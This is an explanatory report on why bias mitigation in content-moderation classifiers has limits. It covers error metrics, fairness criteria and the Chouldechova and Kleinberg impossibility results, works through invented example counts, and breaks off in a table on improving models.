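# The limits of bias mitigation in content-moderation classifiers

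## How moderation classifiers work and what bias in them means

Content moderation means finding material that breaks a platform's rules and deciding what to do about it. Large platforms receive far more posts than people can read, so software does much of the initial screening. A moderation classifier is a model that scores or labels content as harmful under some policy, so that a platform can remove, hide or block it, or send it to a human reviewer. Social networks run these models on posts, news sites on reader comments, and AI companies on chatbot users' prompts and the chatbots' replies.

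Moderation classifiers make more mistakes for some identity groups, dialects and languages than for others. Researchers and companies have spent years trying to even out these errors, an effort called bias mitigation. They have reduced the differences, sometimes by a lot, but have not eliminated them. Whether anyone could eliminate them depends on what counts as bias, which in turn depends on how the classifiers work.

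### From comment to decision

Suppose someone comments on a local news story, "Another gay couple on our street, God help us." A classifier takes the text and returns a score, say 0.74. The platform's system acts on comments that score above a threshold the platform has chosen. It would act on this comment if the threshold were 0.7 but leave it up if the threshold were 0.8.

Platforms must also choose what to do with posts that score above the threshold. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Meta acknowledges that this second system is hard to tune. If it is too aggressive, it removes millions of posts that broke no rule, and if it is not aggressive enough, it misses a screenshot of a banned image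 because the screenshot differs slightly from the original.

According to Meta's *How review teams work*, human reviewers handle content when the software is unsure or has missed something. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever newer systems have consistently outperformed the existing ones in tests. Under this plan, staff still make the most complex and consequential decisions, and users keep the right to appeal.

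Appeals are the last stage, and their outcomes are one of the few ways outsiders can see how often platforms reverse their decisions. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish the outcomes of user complaints. *DSA appeals do they work*, an analysis of those filings, found that 39.1% of decided complaints in the second half of 2025 ended in a reversal. That share is high, but it covers only decisions that users contested, so it isn't an error rate. If the person who wrote the street comment doesn't appeal, the decision isn't counted. Google Search also logged 17.8 million complaints without disclosing how they ended.

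### Two generations of classifier

The best-known older scorer is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the tool, and describes it in terms that fit most classifiers of the period. A client sends a short text and gets back a number between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which roughly means being rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The model has no information about who is writing, to whom, or what came before, so the same words get the same score from a gay man teasing his new neighbours and from a neighbour who wants them gone. It also scored only the first 501 characters.

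Developers build such a scorer from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people label thousands of texts under a policy, and training fits the model to the labels. The policy is never an input, so the model has to infer it from what the labelled texts have in common, and developers have to retrain the model when the policy changes.

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether prompts, replies or posts break a safety policy, often one written into its instructions. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) treats classification as an instruction-following task, with an input that contains the task definition, policies, harm categories, conversation so far and answer format. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model that accepts a custom policy in free text and runs in two modes. One returns a quick verdict, and the other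 writes a short chain of reasoning first, applies the policy and cites the categories violated. An operator could therefore instruct the model to accept reclaimed slurs among friends, which the older scorers could not be told to do.

This adds flexibility, but it also means that whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. Guard models have not replaced the older kind of classifier. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading model, which is also slow and expensive to run. For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, and the policy-reading model examines only that content. If the small classifiers give low scores to abuse in a dialect they handle badly, the policy-reading model never receives the text, even if it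 would handle that dialect better.

### Counting the errors

The error rate of these systems depends on which total the errors are divided by. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, drew 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and labelled them by hand. They judged 2.7% harmful, using Bluesky's own categories, which range from pornography to threats. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.5 with the full written policy in its prompt, found about two thirds of the harmful posts, and a little over half of the posts it flagged were harmful. The counts below are illustrative round numbers that match those rates.

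| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Harmless | 15 | 958 | 973 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of posts that are harmful according to the labels, 27 of 1,000, or 2.7%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flagged, 15 of 973, or 1.5%. The miss rate is the share of harmful posts that it failed to flag, 9 of 27, or 33%. Many papers instead report recall, the share of harmful posts that it did flag, which is 67%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, 18 of 33, or 55%.

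The false positive rate and precision both depend on the same fifteen wrongly flagged posts but give opposite impressions. A harmless post has a 1.5% chance of being flagged, yet nearly half the posts in the moderators' queue are harmless. Both figures are correct, so a developer can report whichever looks better.

Plain accuracy is a worse measure than either. The model in the table classifies 976 of 1,000 posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would get 973 right. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) raise this objection to the European law in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. The law requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining the word.

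Bluesky's deployed system is at the cautious end of the same trade-off. On the random posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, meaning that every post it flagged was harmful but it missed most of the harmful posts. The sample contained so few harmful posts that a single one shifts recall by about four percentage points, so the figures show the trade-off better than they rank the models. The gap between Llama Guard, Meta's specialised guard model, and the general model Meta built it from is harder to attribute to chance. Llama Guard scored 0.14 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while the general model scored 0.44. Adding Bluesky's full policy to the prompt did not close the gap, which shows that a model can be given a policy and still not follow it.

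Calibration concerns the score before any threshold is applied. A score is calibrated if about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful. If all 33 flagged posts in the table had received the same score, it would have to be about 0.55 to be calibrated.

A classifier can also easily lose its calibration when it is moved to a new platform. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half not. Suppose that in such a set a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of harm, or four harmful texts for every harmless one. On Bluesky, harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by about 36 to 1. If harmful and harmless texts otherwise look the same in both places, the ratio at that score becomes 4 to 36, so only about one in ten posts scored 0.8 is harmful.

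### Author, subject and target

Classifier errors can harm a group of people in three ways. Its members may be the authors, as when a classifier flags harmless posts in African-American English more often than harmless posts in other dialects. The group may be the subject of a text, whoever wrote it, as when a news item about a Muslim holiday gets a high score because it contains the word "Muslim". Or its members may be the audience or target of abuse that a classifier let through. These roles can overlap. Early versions of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, where the author is also the subject.

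Researchers can more easily measure how a classifier treats comments about a group than comments by its members, because the text shows the subject but usually not the author's identity. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Civil Comments dataset, which researchers still use in 2026. Crowd workers rated its 1.8 million comments from online forums for toxicity and, for 450,000 of them, recorded which identities the comment mentions. Because people did the labelling, a remark about "same-sex marriage" counts as a mention of gay people even though it contains no word from a list of identity terms. The labels do not record who wrote each comment, so a model could treat every subject in Civil Comments fairly and still over-flag comments written in a particular dialect.

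The raters found 8.0% of all the comments toxic, compared with 13.7% of those mentioning women and 28.4% of those mentioning homosexuality. These figures describe the data that a classifier trained on the dataset learns from. They are not estimates for the internet at large, because the team used a model to preselect some comments so that raters would often see ones that mention identity groups.

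Two harms follow, which this report treats separately. Over-flagging silences people. It means a higher false positive rate for speech by or about a group than for other content. Under-protection leaves people exposed to harm. It means a higher miss rate for harmful content that targets a group, or is written in a particular language or dialect, than for other harmful content. Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that Perspective did both. It disproportionately flagged LGBTQIA+ content, reclaimed slurs and African-American English, while under-detecting hate against marginalised groups.

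The same group can suffer both harms, because the two kinds of error occur on different texts. A friendly comment containing the word "gay" gets a high score because of the word, while a sneer in polite language, with no slur, gets a low one. For any one model, raising the threshold spares the friendly comment but lets more sneers through, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both errors requires a model that scores the sneer higher than the friendly comment.

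### Measures of fairness

The most common criterion comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equalized odds requires that false positive rates and miss rates be the same in every group. For groups A and B this gives two equations:

P(flagged | harmless, A) = P(flagged | harmless, B)

P(flagged | harmful, A) = P(flagged | harmful, B)

Hardt and colleagues also offer a looser version, equal opportunity, which requires equality only among people who merit the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. In moderation, the good outcome for an author is to be left alone, so the counterpart is an equal false positive rate. The analogy is imperfect because a loan decision mainly affects the applicant, while a moderation decision also affects the people a post attacks, and equal false positive rates do not protect them.

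Equal precision requires that flagged posts be harmful equally often in each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this predictive parity and studies it in tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Calibration within groups, as defined by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, requires scores to match the actual frequency of harm in each group at every score level, not just above a single threshold. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier generally cannot meet all these criteria.

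A classifier can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for comments about a particular group. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model on Civil Comments and computed its average calibration error, the typical distance between the score and the observed frequency of toxicity. The error was 0.013 over the whole test set, which is close to perfect, but 0.096 for comments mentioning gay and lesbian people and 0.144 for those mentioning Jewish people. It was higher for all eight identity groups than for comments that mentioned no identity. The overall error is still low because more than nine in ten test comments mention no identity. The group errors may be overstated, since this kind of estimate tends to run high in small samples and the Jewish group has only 83 comments.

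Counterfactual token fairness takes a different approach and compares sentences instead of groups. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, begin with a toxicity model that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Their criterion is that swapping one identity word for another should not change the score by more than a small tolerance:

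|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the score of the original sentence, f(x′) the score after the swap, and ε the tolerance. The test needs no labels, but it covers only the words on the tester's list, and some swaps ought to change the score. For example, "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and focus on comments that raters had judged harmless, where they expect fewer of these pairs. They also note that a classifier can satisfy their criterion and completely fail equalized odds, or the reverse.

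All the group criteria that compare decisions share a weakness: the result depends on the threshold. Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed measures based on ranking. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmless comment scores below a randomly chosen toxic one. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and coin-tossing gives 0.5. Their variants differ in which comments go into the comparison:

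- Subgroup AUC compares harmless and toxic comments that all mention the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that do not. A low value points to over-flagging.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that do not. A low value points to under-protection.

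Here are invented scores from three imaginary classifiers, each of which fails exactly one of these comparisons.

| Comment | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Parking downtown is terrible." (harmless) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "You are a complete moron." (toxic) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "The bakery's lesbian owners are lovely." (harmless) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| "Lesbians shouldn't be allowed near that school." (toxic) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

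Classifier 1 scores the compliment to the bakery as more toxic than the moron insult, which lowers BPSN AUC. Classifier 2 scores the attack on lesbians as less toxic than the complaint about parking, which lowers BNSP AUC. Classifier 3 scores both comments about lesbians between the parking complaint and the insult, but it scores the compliment as more toxic than the attack. Of these three metrics, that error lowers only subgroup AUC.

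The first version of Perspective's toxicity model resembled classifier 1. On simple test sentences containing the word "homosexual", Borkan and colleagues measured a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BPSN AUC of 0.43. The model could tell toxic sentences with that word from harmless ones almost perfectly, but it ranked the harmless ones above unrelated toxic sentences more often than not. In a later version that Jigsaw built with a mitigation technique, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

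Ranking measures can also miss bias that shifts scores without changing their order. If harmless comments about a group rise from 0.1 to 0.4 while every toxic comment stays above 0.6, all three AUCs still equal 1.0, but a platform with a threshold of 0.3 would now flag those harmless comments. For this reason the same paper adds the average equality gap, which compares a group's scores with the background's and runs from −0.5 to 0.5, with 0 as the ideal. Between the two versions of Perspective, mitigation repaired much of the ranking, but the gap for harmless sentences containing "gay" fell only from 0.48 to 0.47.

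### What removing bias would have to mean

Bias enters these systems in several ways. Training data are skewed because words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear relatively often in comments that raters labelled toxic. Raters also disagree about borderline cases, because their backgrounds and beliefs shape what they call harmful. A classifier that sees only one sentence has little context for telling a reclaimed slur from an attack. Language coverage is also uneven. Perspective handled 18 languages, and Meta says its newest systems cover those spoken by 98% of people online, but a classifier can make more mistakes in some of the languages it covers than in others.

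Removing bias entirely would mean different things under different measures. Under equalized odds, error rates would be the same for every group, though the classifier could still perform badly for all of them. Under calibration within groups, a given score would indicate the same likelihood of a violation whichever group the text is about, even if harmless posts about one group were flagged more often. Under counterfactual token fairness, swapping one identity word for another would not change the score.

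A classifier that made no mistakes would satisfy equalized odds, equal precision and calibration all at once. It would still fail an unrestricted word-swap test if it rightly flagged "That's so gay" and rightly passed "That's so straight". Mistakes are also judged against a set of labels, so people would first have to agree on the labels. Without a perfect classifier and agreed labels, a claim to have removed bias has to specify the measure, the groups, the labels, the texts and, for any measure of decisions, the threshold, because the same classifier may fail if any one of these changes.

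## Why fairness criteria conflict when groups differ in base rates

The mathematical work on this conflict grew out of a dispute about criminal justice. In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. As Chouldechova recounts, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was right equally often for both groups. Both statements were true of the data, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Within months, researchers had proved that an imperfect tool cannot meet both sides' standards of fairness when the groups' rates differ.

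Content moderation has the same structure, with toxic comments in place of reoffending defendants.

### The conflict in counts

A hypothetical platform has 10,000 comments that mention a certain group, 20% of them toxic, and 20,000 that do not, 5% of them toxic. Such a gap is plausible, since the Civil Comments labels show a larger one for comments mentioning homosexuality. In each set, the platform's classifier misses 30% of the toxic comments, and 80% of its flags are correct.

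| | Comments mentioning the group | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 8,000 | 19,000 |
| Toxic and flagged | 1,400 | 700 |
| Harmless but flagged | 350 | 175 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 4.4% | 0.9% |

The classifier has the same precision and miss rate on both sets, but it is 4.75 times as likely to flag a harmless comment if the comment mentions the group. At 80% precision, it makes one wrong flag for every four right ones. The set that mentions the group has more toxic comments, so the classifier makes more right flags there and therefore more wrong ones. The false positive rate divides those wrong flags by the number of harmless comments, which is also smaller in that set.

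Chouldechova puts this into one equation:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the precision and FNR the miss rate. The first factor is the number of toxic comments per harmless one, the second is the number of wrong flags per right one, and the third is the share of toxic comments caught. Their product is the number of wrong flags per harmless comment. The equation follows from the definitions of these rates, so it holds for any classifier. For the comments mentioning the group, it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.7, or 4.4%. For the others, it gives 0.053 × 0.25 × 0.7, or 0.9%. If precision and miss rate are equal in both sets, the false positive rate for comments mentioning the group must be 4.75 times as high, which is the ratio of the first factors. The false positive rates can then be equal only if the base rates are equal, the classifier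 makes no wrong flags, or it catches no toxic comments.

If the classifier instead has the same error rates in both sets, with a false positive rate of 0.9% and a false negative rate of 30%, it still catches 1,400 toxic comments about the group but wrongly flags only about 74 harmless ones. Its precision on comments about the group is then 95%, while its precision on the other comments is still 80%. Flags on the other comments are therefore about four times as likely to be wrong.

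The example holds miss rates equal to keep the arithmetic simple. With one threshold for everyone, all the rates usually differ between groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a calibrated score with a threshold of 0.5 and base rates of 50% and 30%. Precision is similar in the two groups, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the miss rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. The classifier wrongly flags a larger share of harmless comments in the group with the higher base rate and misses a larger share of harmful comments in the other.

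### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's equation is about yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share s of the comments scored s are toxic.
- Balance for the negative class: harmless comments have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: toxic comments have the same average score in both groups.

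The two balance conditions are the score versions of equal false positive rates and equal miss rates. According to the theorem, all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. Suppose a group has N comments, of which μ are toxic. If 100 of them score 0.8, those scores add up to 80, and by calibration 80 of the comments are toxic. The same is true at every score level, so all the scores in the group add up to μ. The total can also be computed another way. If harmless comments average x and toxic ones average y, then

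(N − μ)x + μy = μ

Dividing by N and writing p for the base rate μ/N gives

x = p/(1−p) × (1 − y)

Each group has one such equation, and the balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both. In the example, the equations are x = 0.25(1 − y) and x = 0.053(1 − y). These lines have different slopes and cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where every harmless comment scores 0 and every toxic comment scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the lines would coincide and any point on them would satisfy both equations.

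To check this, we can turn the invented classifier into a scorer by giving every flagged comment a score of 0.8, every unflagged comment about the group 0.073, and every other unflagged comment 0.016. These scores are calibrated in both sets. Average scores are almost balanced for toxic comments (0.58 for those about the group and 0.56 for the rest) but not for harmless ones (0.10 and 0.02).

The theorem applies to any method of scoring, including a panel of people or a model that is told which group each comment mentions. It holds even if the scores are based on the true probability of toxicity given the observed features, so better estimates do not remove the conflict.

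Kleinberg and colleagues show that when base rates are equal, giving every comment the same score meets all three conditions. Such a scorer is useless, however, and a useful one that meets them may not exist. A developer also can't avoid the conflict by choosing test comments so that both sets are 20% toxic. The invented classifier would still wrongly flag 4.4% of harmless comments in one set and 0.9% in the other, and its precision on the second set would rise to 95%. The balanced test would therefore show a gap in precision as well as the gap in false positive rates already present in the original data.

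What if the conditions only have to hold approximately? Kleinberg and colleagues allow each equality to be off by a proportion ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or toxic comments in both groups average at least 1 − f(ε), where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

With a tolerance of 1%, f is about 0.105. The base rates in the example differ by 0.15, so toxic comments would have to average at least 0.895. With a tolerance of 5%, f is about 0.32, and the theorem no longer restricts the example.

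However, that bound is loose. If the scores are exactly calibrated and the two averages match to within 5%, toxic comments about the group must have an average score of nearly 0.99. The requirement is strict because the tolerance is proportional. Harmless comments outside the group have an average score of 0.02, and 5% of that is 0.001.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), which extends the impossibility question to every finite checklist of criteria, cites a proof that equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration. However, according to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed that calibrated scores can sometimes support yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates. Their result is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, whose balance conditions concern average scores, and with Chouldechova's equation, since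 the precision of those decisions would still differ between groups.

### Which gaps the base rates explain

The theorem shows that fairness criteria can conflict when groups differ in base rates. It does not show that a gap in a particular classifier is unavoidable, so the theorem alone does not justify one.

Suppose an audit of the invented platform finds the same miss rates but a false positive rate of 8% for comments about the group. The classifier then wrongly flags 640 of these comments instead of 350, and its precision on them falls to 69%. It now fails on both error rates and precision, so it is performing worse on these comments rather than trading one criterion for the other.

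Even the original 350 wrong flags could be reduced. At the same miss rate of 30%, the classifier wrongly flags 4.4% of harmless comments about the group but only 0.9% of other harmless comments, so it is worse at telling toxic from harmless when the group comes up. If it did as well on comments about the group as on the others, it would make 74 wrong flags. The theorem allows this and implies only that precision would then be unequal. Flags on comments about the group would be more reliable, which few people would complain about.

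Real classifiers have had avoidable gaps like this. The early Perspective model rated many harmless sentences containing "homosexual" as more toxic than unrelated toxic ones, and differences in base rates don't make such errors unavoidable. The language model that Surana trained on Civil Comments was poorly calibrated for every identity group, so a lack of balance in its scores can't be explained as a tradeoff for calibration.

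The equation can help separate the causes of a gap in false positive rates. If COMPAS had had equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups, the base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants would have made its false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The reported ratio was nearly 2, in part because the tool also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended. An auditor could do the same calculation for a moderation classifier if the labels used to estimate the base rates are sound, but raters often disagree about those labels.

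### What a moderator gives up

Suppose the platform decides that its false positive rates should match. What it loses depends on how it gets there.

| | Wrong flags, group | Toxic comments missed, group | Wrong flags, others | Toxic comments missed, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (equal precision) | 350 | 600 | 175 | 300 |
| Higher threshold for the group | 74 | about 1,100 | 175 | 300 |
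| Random flags on other comments | 350 | 600 | 831 | 300 |
| Better model for the group | 74 | 600 | 175 | 300 |

If the platform keeps equal precision, its reviewers can trust every flag equally, but 350 harmless comments about the group are flagged. Equal precision also doesn't ensure that the comments left up are equally likely to be toxic. In the example, 7% of the unflagged comments about the group are toxic, compared with 1.6% of other unflagged comments.

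A separate, higher threshold for comments about the group would reduce over-flagging, but it would also miss more toxic comments. How many more depends on how the scores are distributed. If harmless and toxic scores each follow a bell curve with the same spread, as assumed in the table, bringing the false positive rate down to 0.9% raises the miss rate from 30% to about 55%. The platform then flags 276 fewer harmless comments but lets through about 500 more toxic ones, some of them attacks on the group itself. The miss rates, which were equal before, now differ between groups. A separate threshold gives the platform only one number to adjust per group, so in general it can match one error rate across groups but not both.

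Separate thresholds also require the platform to identify which comments mention the group. On live traffic, that means running a second classifier with errors of its own.

The random flags are absurd, but they satisfy equalized odds, which requires only that error rates be equal. A platform can meet it by making moderation worse for everyone else. Here, it would ignore 1.5% of its flags on other comments and randomly flag 3.5% of the remaining ones. Both error rates would then match those for comments about the group, but precision on the other comments would fall from 80% to 46%, and no comment about the group would be treated any better.

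The remaining option in the table is a better model for comments about the group. It is the only option that doesn't add mistakes for anyone, but it requires new data or new training rather than changing a setting.

Even when scores are calibrated in every group, a single threshold does not in general equalize precision across groups, according to *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019). Under a mild condition, separate thresholds for each group can equalize either precision or the share of unflagged items that are harmless, but not both.

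Canetti and colleagues then let the system decline to decide some cases. If it declines enough cases to leave the remaining scores identically distributed in the two groups, the remaining cases have equal base rates, so precision, negative predictive value and both error rates can all be equal among them. Unlike ordinary abstention, this requires the system to give up some cases it was confident about. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem still applies to the whole process, including whoever handles the declined cases, which on a platform would be the human reviewers.

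The choice of criterion should depend on what a flag does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads. In moderation, if a flag deletes a comment, false positives silence people directly. If it only queues the comment for review, a miss may be worse, because no reviewer will see the missed comment.

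### Near-equality and compromise

Platforms don't need error rates to match exactly across groups, and *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) bases its reply to the theorem on this. The paper examines how many combinations of precision, false positive rate and miss rate become possible if each may differ between groups by a small margin. With a margin of five percentage points, it finds many, often even when base rates differ by 10 points and sometimes when they differ by 20. The most combinations are possible when base rates are near 50% and when precision is high.

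They also give an exact formula for a version that uses overall accuracy instead of precision. If d is the difference in base rates and γ the margin, the feasible share of all combinations of false positive rate and miss rate is

4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

For the invented platform, with d = 0.15 and γ = 0.05, that is 89%. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because equal accuracy is easy to achieve when even a program that never flags anything scores well on accuracy.

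The version with precision is more relevant, and the invented platform already meets it. Precision and miss rates are identical, and the false positive rates differ by 3.5 points, which is within the five-point margin. Near-equality in Bell and colleagues' sense is therefore possible here, but only because both false positive rates are low, as they nearly always are when most comments are harmless. The gap falls within the margin even though the higher rate is 4.75 times the lower one. On a platform with a million harmless comments about the group, those 3.5 points amount to about 35,000 extra wrong flags.

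Measuring ratios instead doesn't resolve the conflict, because the result depends on which outcome is compared. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the four-fifths rule from US employment law, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. If "selected" means that a harmless comment stays up, the rates are 95.6% and 99.1%, and the platform passes easily. If the same decisions are compared by their rates of wrongful flagging, 4.4% and 0.9%, the platform fails by a wide margin.

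Bell and colleagues also tested their idea on five real datasets, covering subjects such as exams, loans, diabetes and employment. In 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and group, they found a set of people to select that satisfied all three criteria without lowering precision. One of the three failures, a German exam in Ukraine, is the closest match to the invented platform, with base rates of 27% for rural pupils and 8.6% for urban ones. By Chouldechova's equation, a short enough list should have met a plain five-point margin there, so the experiments appear to have applied a stricter test. Bell and colleagues do show that the theorem is less restrictive than its nickname, "the impossibility theorem", suggests. How much this helps a platform depends on the margin, and a margin that suits exam results may be far too wide for wrongly flagged comments.

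Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, look for the best compromise between fairness criteria. Their method sorts a finished model's scores into bins and moves some items to other bins, with different probabilities for each group. An optimizer searches for the smallest movement that keeps three criteria within chosen tolerances, and it can certify how close its solution is to the best possible. The criteria are equalized odds, equal precision in each bin, and demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of scores in both groups.

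In one test on US census data about poverty, the method cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.021 to 0.011 and the violation of equalized odds from 0.033 to 0.014. The model's ability to rank people barely changed, but the precision violation rose from 0.147 to 0.155. Hsu and colleagues report that in further tests, which averaged over the method's random moves, all three violations fell on every dataset. None of the data came from content moderation.

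The invented platform shows two difficulties with applying these results to moderation. The first is that Hsu and colleagues measure a violation by the largest difference in any single bin, and small differences can add up across bins. If five bins lie above the threshold, and the share of harmless comments falling in each is 0.7 points higher for one group than for the other, the largest violation is 0.7 points but the false positive rates differ by 3.5 points. Hsu and colleagues say that their definitions differ from those of Kleinberg and colleagues, which is why their results do not contradict the theorem.

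The other difficulty is demographic parity, which would require the platform to flag the same share of both sets of comments. The platform flags 4.4% of the other comments, and if it flagged only 4.4% of those about the group, it would miss at least 78% of the toxic ones even if every flag were right. Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. With a base rate of p, the share of comments flagged is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, so if two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their shares can match only when the classifier flags toxic and harmless comments at the same rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also concludes that satisfying both amounts to random selection. A platform that used the compromise method would do better to leave demographic parity out.

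Another way to avoid the conflict is to stop treating base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* considers people who adjust their behaviour to the decision rule, and proves that some rules then achieve both equal error rates and equal precision. On a platform, this would mean that the moderation rule changed how many toxic comments people wrote. The proof shows that such rules can exist, but it does not give moderators one they can use today.

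### Whether equal error rates are worth having

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that the theorem describes a conflict between mostly flawed criteria, so giving one up sacrifices little. It proposes instead to estimate each case's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone.

In a later version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) develop the argument with a medical example. In a national survey, about 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes. If doctors screen everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, they screen 79% of the Asian Americans who do not have diabetes and 67% of the white Americans who do not. The false positive rates differ even though every patient faces the same standard. To equalize the rates, doctors would have to turn away some people at higher risk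 and test others at lower risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy with the best results has unequal false positive rates. They add that the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate equality.

Economists call this problem inframarginality. A threshold treats people differently only at the margin, where a slightly higher score would change the decision. Error rates also average over people far from the margin, so they depend on the shape of the whole distribution of scores.

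The calibrated scorer built earlier fits this description. It gives flagged comments a score of 0.8 and all others 0.073 or less. Applying any threshold between those scores to all 30,000 comments produces the figures in the first table. No comment about the group faces a stricter standard, yet the false positive rates still differ by a factor of 4.75. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors are right that the gap alone does not prove unequal treatment.

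Corbett-Davies and Goel also show that worse prediction can equalize false positive rates. They took risk estimates for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and progressively blurred those for Black defendants by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together. The false positive rates became equal once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. Similarly, if the invented platform scores every comment about the group at its base rate of 0.20, a threshold of 0.5 will flag none of them. The false positive rate will be zero, but the group will get no protection. Equalized odds would detect this because it also compares miss rates, but a platform that reports only false positives would look excellent.

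The argument for a single threshold is less secure in moderation than in medicine, though. In the diabetes example the patient bears both the inconvenience of an unnecessary test and the harm of a missed diagnosis. In moderation, the author bears the cost of a wrongful removal and other people bear the cost of a miss. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors accept that such spillovers can justify different thresholds. In a simple version of their formula, the best threshold is

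t = cost of a wrong flag / (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

If missing an attack on a group and wrongly removing speech about it are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.25. If a wrongful removal is three times as harmful, because it shuts people out of discussions about themselves, the threshold rises to 0.75. The same reasoning can therefore still lead to a different threshold for each group. Whether a group's threshold should be higher or lower depends on which harm one thinks is worse, and equalizing error rates does not settle that.

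The argument also assumes that the scores capture the actual risk, which calibration alone doesn't ensure. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood. Its scores can be calibrated even though it refuses loans to creditworthy people in poorer areas. A toxicity model that relied mainly on whether a comment mentions the group would have the same fault. A gap in error rates is therefore a reason to examine the model more closely, though it doesn't show what is wrong.

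### Whether better models dissolve the conflict

Perfect prediction is one of the theorem's exceptions, so in one sense better classifiers do make the problem go away. The table shows the invented platform with increasingly better classifiers, each with the same precision and miss rate in both sets.

| Precision | Miss rate | Wrong flags, group | Wrong flags, others | Gap in false positive rates | Ratio |
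|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 350 (4.4%) | 175 (0.9%) | 3.5 points | 4.75 |
| 95% | 10% | 95 (1.2%) | 47 (0.25%) | 0.9 points | 4.75 |
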